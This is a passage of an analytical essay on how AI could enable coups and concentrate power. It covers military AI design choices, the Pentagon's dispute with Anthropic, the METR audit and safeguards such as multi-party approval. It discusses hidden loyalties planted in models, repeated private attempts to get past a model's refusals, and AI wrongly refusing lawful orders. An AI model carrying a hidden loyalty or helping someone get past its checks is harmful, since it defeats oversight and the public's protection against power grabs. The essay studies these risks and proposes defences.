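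AI bought by other local agencies made no clear difference, so the result does not merely reflect places that like new technology or are well run. But the estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to about a half. The police also chose where to use the technology, and may have adopted other methods along with it. The study counts protests that reached the news, so it cannot show whether people had fewer grievances or were more afraid. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

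The study also gives some early evidence on automated policing. A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The technology replaced some of the officers who would have had to confront a crowd, but people still had to study the results and make the arrests.

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who are not protesting. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) found that as digital surveillance spread in China, local governments arrested more political activists and provided fewer public services. A government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep everyone content. This supports the worry that Oman's route could close, although people operated the surveillance system in China.

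Newer AI can take over more of the desk work of surveillance. Suppose a city's cameras flag 10,000 people a month and an officer needs two hours to examine each file. The city would need 125 officers, each working 160 hours a month. If AI cleared 95% of the files, six or seven officers would be enough. Rulers may find it harder to use the technology on the state's own staff. Chinese bureaucrats resisted a system that monitored them for corruption, and they had more power to stop it than protesters do.

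### From partial to full automation

In Moscow the outcome depended on Grachev's paratroopers and perhaps 20 commanders of a special unit. A ruler could automate forces like these long before AI could run the whole economy. Soldiers' power to refuse orders might therefore disappear first, while the government still needed people's work and taxes. The ruler would then have reason to keep people healthy and educated but much less reason to tolerate opposition.

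Keeping power has usually required more people than seizing it. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's coup report, describes a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one after widespread discontent, because the country could not function well without the cooperation of the rest of society. AI would have to replace workers and officials as well as soldiers before a ruler could ignore such discontent.

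History supports the claim that a fully automated state would free its ruler from real restraints, but it gives little idea how badly the ruler would then behave. Soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders, so needing them never guaranteed restraint. Oil states range from democratic Norway to autocratic Equatorial Guinea, and even the worst of them still needed soldiers and guards who might have refused. A democracy that automated its government would, like Norway, start with courts and a habit of obeying them. But until now, judges have relied on officials and police to carry out their rulings. In a fully automated state, a ruling against the president would have force only if the AI systems had instructions to obey it.

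## Who would command the AI workers, and what could restrain them?

The few companies that train the strongest AI write its first instructions, including any to obey a court. Customers, including governments, can press these companies to change the instructions, or can buy from a competitor.

### Who has the strongest AI

Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for all leading developers to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Keeping up with these four is expensive. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, more than any company before it. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and one in ten used at least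 $23,000 worth, according to the company's *Research acceleration*.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The gap is wider for hacking, which would be more useful in a coup than most other skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the best open model matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

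A few months is a substantial gap when AI improves this fast. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that closed models could complete about half of the tasks that take experts 8 to 12 hours, with open models 4.4 months behind. Mozilla also estimates that the length of task closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, open models could complete about half of the tasks that take experts about 5 to 7 hours.

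Many people who download a leading open model can't run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 AI chips. Open models therefore protect against exclusive access mainly by helping governments, large companies and cloud customers. A town council could download Kimi K3, but would have to pay someone else to run it.

All these comparisons leave out models that developers keep private. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. If a developer's best private model is two months ahead of its best public one, a rival that relies on downloadable models is about five months behind instead of three.

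### METR's view inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives outsiders a rare look at what a leading developer can do with its private models. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

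Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI's help with research had probably caused most of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data arrived.

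Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Since progress only doubled, either their estimates were too high or other parts of the research did not speed up nearly as much. The finding covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so it is weaker evidence about choosing research questions, where AI has done worse.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, so readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see. METR takes no payment for this work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but it needs companies to keep giving it access.

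The access did reveal something the public would not otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little idea how close the company was to a twofold speedup.

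In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic decides for now who may check its claims, and it has given elected representatives less access than METR. The House of Commons business committee asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, accepted in the refusal letter that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy seems a reasonable answer to the worry about helping competitors, although every extra reader adds some risk of a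 leak.

### Whether one developer could pull away

Faster research turns a small lead into a large one only under certain conditions. Suppose a rival is three months behind the leader, and then AI doubles the leader's pace of research. The table shows the lead a year later, measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| When the rival's pace also doubles | Lead after a year |
|---|---|
| At the same time | 3 months |
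| Three months later, when its own AI is as good | 6 months |
| Not within the year | 15 months |

A single doubling of the leader's pace does not put it out of reach if the rival soon gets the same benefit, but repeated doublings might. If the leader's pace doubled again every three months, and the rival followed exactly the same path three months later, the leader would end the year ahead by as much progress as 48 months at the old pace would have produced. The rival would still need only three months to reach the leader's current position, but a leader who wanted to seize power might not need that long.

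If Anthropic published the redacted details of what was driving the speed-up, rivals could catch up sooner and power would be less concentrated, but all of them would build dangerous systems faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions because of this second effect. But withholding the details also helps Anthropic keep its lead, which benefits the company and harms the public by concentrating power, so it would be better if someone other than Anthropic decided whether to publish them.

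Rivals seem to be finding their own ways to speed up. At OpenAI, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete by themselves rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. A bottleneck that METR missed could also slow the leader. But outsiders will probably get little warning from the market for AI chips, because faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic.

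A leading AI company could also choose to wait. In late November, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to improve safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. If rivals carry on, a delay like this narrows the company's lead, which reduces the danger from that company but may leave the most capable system with a less careful rival.

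### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military and Anthropic have already disputed who may decide what an AI system does. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two then failed to agree on terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States.

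In February 2026 Anthropic rejected a request from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to drop these limits. In March the government declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. This let the government stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in military work. It normally reserves the label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

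The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether the military or its supplier should choose among lawful uses of AI. The Pentagon was not asking for an AI that would break the law. The two sides describe Anthropic's limits differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

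Courts have reached opposite conclusions about the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority held that balancing the risks was up to the president and the secretary of war (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges also noted that the restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

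Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, points out that Anthropic later resolved those refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The government also did not have to show that Anthropic meant harm.

The ruling makes sense from a commander's point of view, because a supplier that can stop an army's AI from spying on citizens might also be able to stop it from defending them. But the same influence could protect the public if a commander gave an unlawful order. The law firm asks whether a haulage company that refused to send its drivers into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply-chain risk too. If so, the ruling could weaken people's ability to refuse as well as AI's.

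On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflicting California ruling improve Anthropic's chances.

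The dispute also shows how hard it can be to replace a supplier quickly. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. But one company's refusal restrains a government only until it finds a developer that sets fewer conditions.

### One order under three designs

Human staff can restrain a commander by refusing unlawful orders, and replacing them with AI that always obeys removes that restraint. AI that refuses unlawful orders restores it, but will sometimes refuse lawful orders by mistake, so the commander still has part of the principal-agent problem.

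Suppose AI units guard a capital city. The president reports a bomb threat and orders them to keep everyone out of parliament on the night legislators are due to vote on removing the president. The order could save hundreds of lives if the threat is real, but it is the start of a coup if the president invented it.

Units that obey the commander will close the building whether or not the threat is real. Units that put the law first have to judge whether it is real, and the president's staff may control most of the evidence. A third design would require approval from two of three people, such as a minister, the speaker of parliament and a senior judge.

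The table compares the designs over 1,000 orders, 990 lawful and 10 unlawful. Under its assumptions, the law-first units recognise 90% of unlawful orders and wrongly refuse 2% of lawful ones, and each approver independently approves 98% of lawful orders and 20% of unlawful ones.

| Design | Unlawful orders carried out | Lawful orders refused |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the commander | 10 | 0 |
| Obey the law first | 1 | 20 |
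| Two of three approvers | 1 | 1 |
| Two of three approvers, all loyal to the commander | 10 | 1 |

In the last row, each approver accepts 90% of unlawful orders, and the safeguard almost disappears. Requiring approval is useful only if the commander cannot choose the approvers. Approval is also slow. A real bomb might explode while the approvers deliberated, and if all three spent ten minutes on each order, 1,000 orders would take 500 hours of their combined time. This design therefore suits rare and serious orders, such as using force against a legislature or changing the AI's own instructions.

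The law-first units refuse nine unlawful orders but also mistakenly refuse 20 lawful ones. A president who never plans a coup has to deal with the mistaken refusals and gains little from the other nine, so even an honest president might prefer obedient units. The public would probably prefer the law-first units, which is a good reason for a legislature to set the rule instead of leaving it to whoever buys the robots.

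If AI units only refuse an order to lock the doors of parliament, the president can still look for human police to do it. Units that defended parliament by force would protect it better, but they would need permission to attack their own commander. People who fear losing control of AI would be even less willing to grant that permission than a right to refuse orders.

Training AI workers to put the law above their instructions only stops them from doing what the law forbids. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains AI engineers to follow all legal instructions. Some staff want to add ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would hurt productivity. The AI engineers will build a hidden loyalty into the next model if a manager asks, because no law forbids it. Legislators could ban hidden loyalties, but they would have to do so before anyone gave the instruction.

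### Published rules and tests of refusal

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic shares Forethought's worry that AI could replace the many people needed for power grabs such as coups. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with a power grab, as some of those people might have, even if Anthropic itself asks. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair and whether the powerful are accountable and act openly.

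Under the constitution, Claude should also not undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. Claude may refuse to help with a coup, but it should not sabotage efforts to replace it. This is a reasonable compromise while nobody can be sure that an AI's judgment is sound. But a ruler with another model ready could switch off the one that refused, so refusal offers the most protection when replacement would take months. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainstream models, and the company trains some specialised ones differently.

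The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave, ruled out helping with mass surveillance or eroding people's participation in civic life. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown. Microsoft's rules protect better against AI that acts against everyone's wishes than against a general who has full control of it, because obeying the general also counts as human control.

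In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars propose that designers build AI agents, especially those used in government, to refuse illegal actions even when their principals demand them. Refusals would then depend on laws, which a legislature can change, rather than on a company's values. This would also weaken the complaint that a private supplier is overruling an elected government. However, a ruler who controls the legislature could still legalise an action before ordering it.

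None of these documents shows how a model will behave under pressure. In the commercial experiments by Shen and colleagues and by Lynch and colleagues, the same model could behave well in one run and badly in another. A model might treat an order to close a parliament more seriously or more naively than it treated those commercial scenarios.

A good test would stage both such orders and lawful emergencies, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. It would also need many trials. If a model refuses all of 100 staged unlawful orders, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, a commander who rehearsed privately 20 independent times would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. Recording every request in a log the commander cannot alter would make such attempts riskier.

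### Other proposed safeguards

Rules and refusal tests offer little protection against a secret loyalty, since a compromised model would follow the published rules until it had a chance to act on that loyalty. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. It also recommends security strong enough to stop even senior executives from accessing versions without safeguards.

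METR's work at Anthropic is a useful guide to how such an audit might go, although METR was studying a different question. Anthropic answered most requests but withheld a few items it thought too sensitive. That may do little harm when the company is honest. But an executive who had planted a loyalty would withhold the files that revealed it, so the auditor should choose what to inspect.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that in October the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. People who work inside a company for months are more likely to notice something odd than inspectors who arrive just before the army buys a system. But the arrangement is voluntary. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the British committee wants a regulator with legal powers to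 demand independent checks and halt risky training. The committee also lists weak protection for whistleblowers among the gaps in current law.

A regulator would need money as well as powers. The US government's AI evaluation body gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. OpenAI's heaviest users each use $23,000 worth of AI a day, and at that rate the US body's annual budget would pay for one person's use for about 14 months.

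Governments could also buy military AI from several suppliers, as Forethought proposes. Suppose each supplier independently has a 10% chance of selling systems with a hidden loyalty. If one supplier provides the whole force, there is a 10% chance that all of it is compromised. If three suppliers each provide a third, the chance that most of the force is compromised falls to 2.8%, but the chance that at least a third of it is compromised rises to 27%.

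Using several suppliers of military AI makes a coup harder if a plotter needs most of the army, but easier if a third is enough because the other units would stand by. Those units would therefore need clear instructions to protect the government. Using several suppliers also doesn't protect against a commander whom all the systems openly obey, so Forethought adds that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

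Forethought also wants developers to share their strongest systems with several independent institutions. A parliament with a model as good as the president's could examine an emergency order for itself, or look for hidden loyalties in other systems. Releasing the weights to everyone would spread access further, but nobody can reliably recall a model once people have copied it widely. Sharing with selected institutions carries less risk of misuse, provided the government does not control all of them.

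Legal liability is better suited to restraining AI-run companies than to preventing coups, because the winner of a coup would control the courts. Even for companies, ordinary liability may be too weak. Suppose an AI-run company has assets of 50 and each year has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 in damage. The expected damage is 10 a year, but the owners can lose only their 50, so their expected loss is 0.5 a year. A safeguard that costs 2 a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by 5 but the owners' expected loss by only 0.25, so they would not buy it.

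If the law made the company insure against the full 1,000, the premium would be about 10, or 5 with the safeguard, so buying the safeguard would be worthwhile. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company. In a human firm, managers who might go to prison have a similar reason to be careful. An AI-run firm has few such people, so the law would have to place more of the responsibility on owners and directors.

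### Who could remove the safeguards

The people these safeguards restrain may be powerful enough to remove them. Forethought accepts that this could happen. In one of its scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media protest, but the courts allow it. President Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, an approach that would leave the safeguards under the control of the person best placed to misuse the systems.

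Safeguards can also entrench whoever runs them. A developer that can veto military uses has a power nobody elected it to hold, and could demand favours for lifting the veto. A regulator could write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. If opposition politicians had to approve serious orders, they might block lawful orders from an elected government. Anthropic argues that the appeals court interpreted a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers so broadly that it could apply to any contractor, which suggests that a security measure could easily become a way to punish critics.

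Forethought replies that one person can't remove every safeguard. A president cannot switch off restrictions that a supplier enforces technically, and a company cannot abolish government oversight. Leaders are also less likely to drop safeguards that have few drawbacks and convincing arguments for them. Many leaders might never consider a coup unless they saw an easy opportunity, so even an imperfect obstacle could keep them from thinking of it.

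The first reply is strongest when separate institutions control the safeguards. Suppose a leader has to remove five safeguards and has a 70% chance of removing each. The chance of removing all five is 17% if five independent bodies control them, but 70% if one compliant agency controls them all. The Pentagon's dispute suggests that the supplier's restrictions are a fragile safeguard, since a government that cannot force a company to lift them can try to replace the company.

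Separation also limits the danger of entrenchment, as long as each body can block an action but not order one. A developer that refuses to supply an army can weaken a country's defence, but it cannot use the army to take power. Too many vetoes would leave a government unable to respond to an attack, so few orders should need outside approval.

Forethought's last reply is that even powerful people should want these protections, because someone else may win. A president will eventually leave office, and the head of one AI company may fear the head of another. This argument is most persuasive while nobody knows who will win. A leader who already commands a loyal AI workforce has much less reason to accept limits, and fewer human soldiers and officials are left to insist on them.
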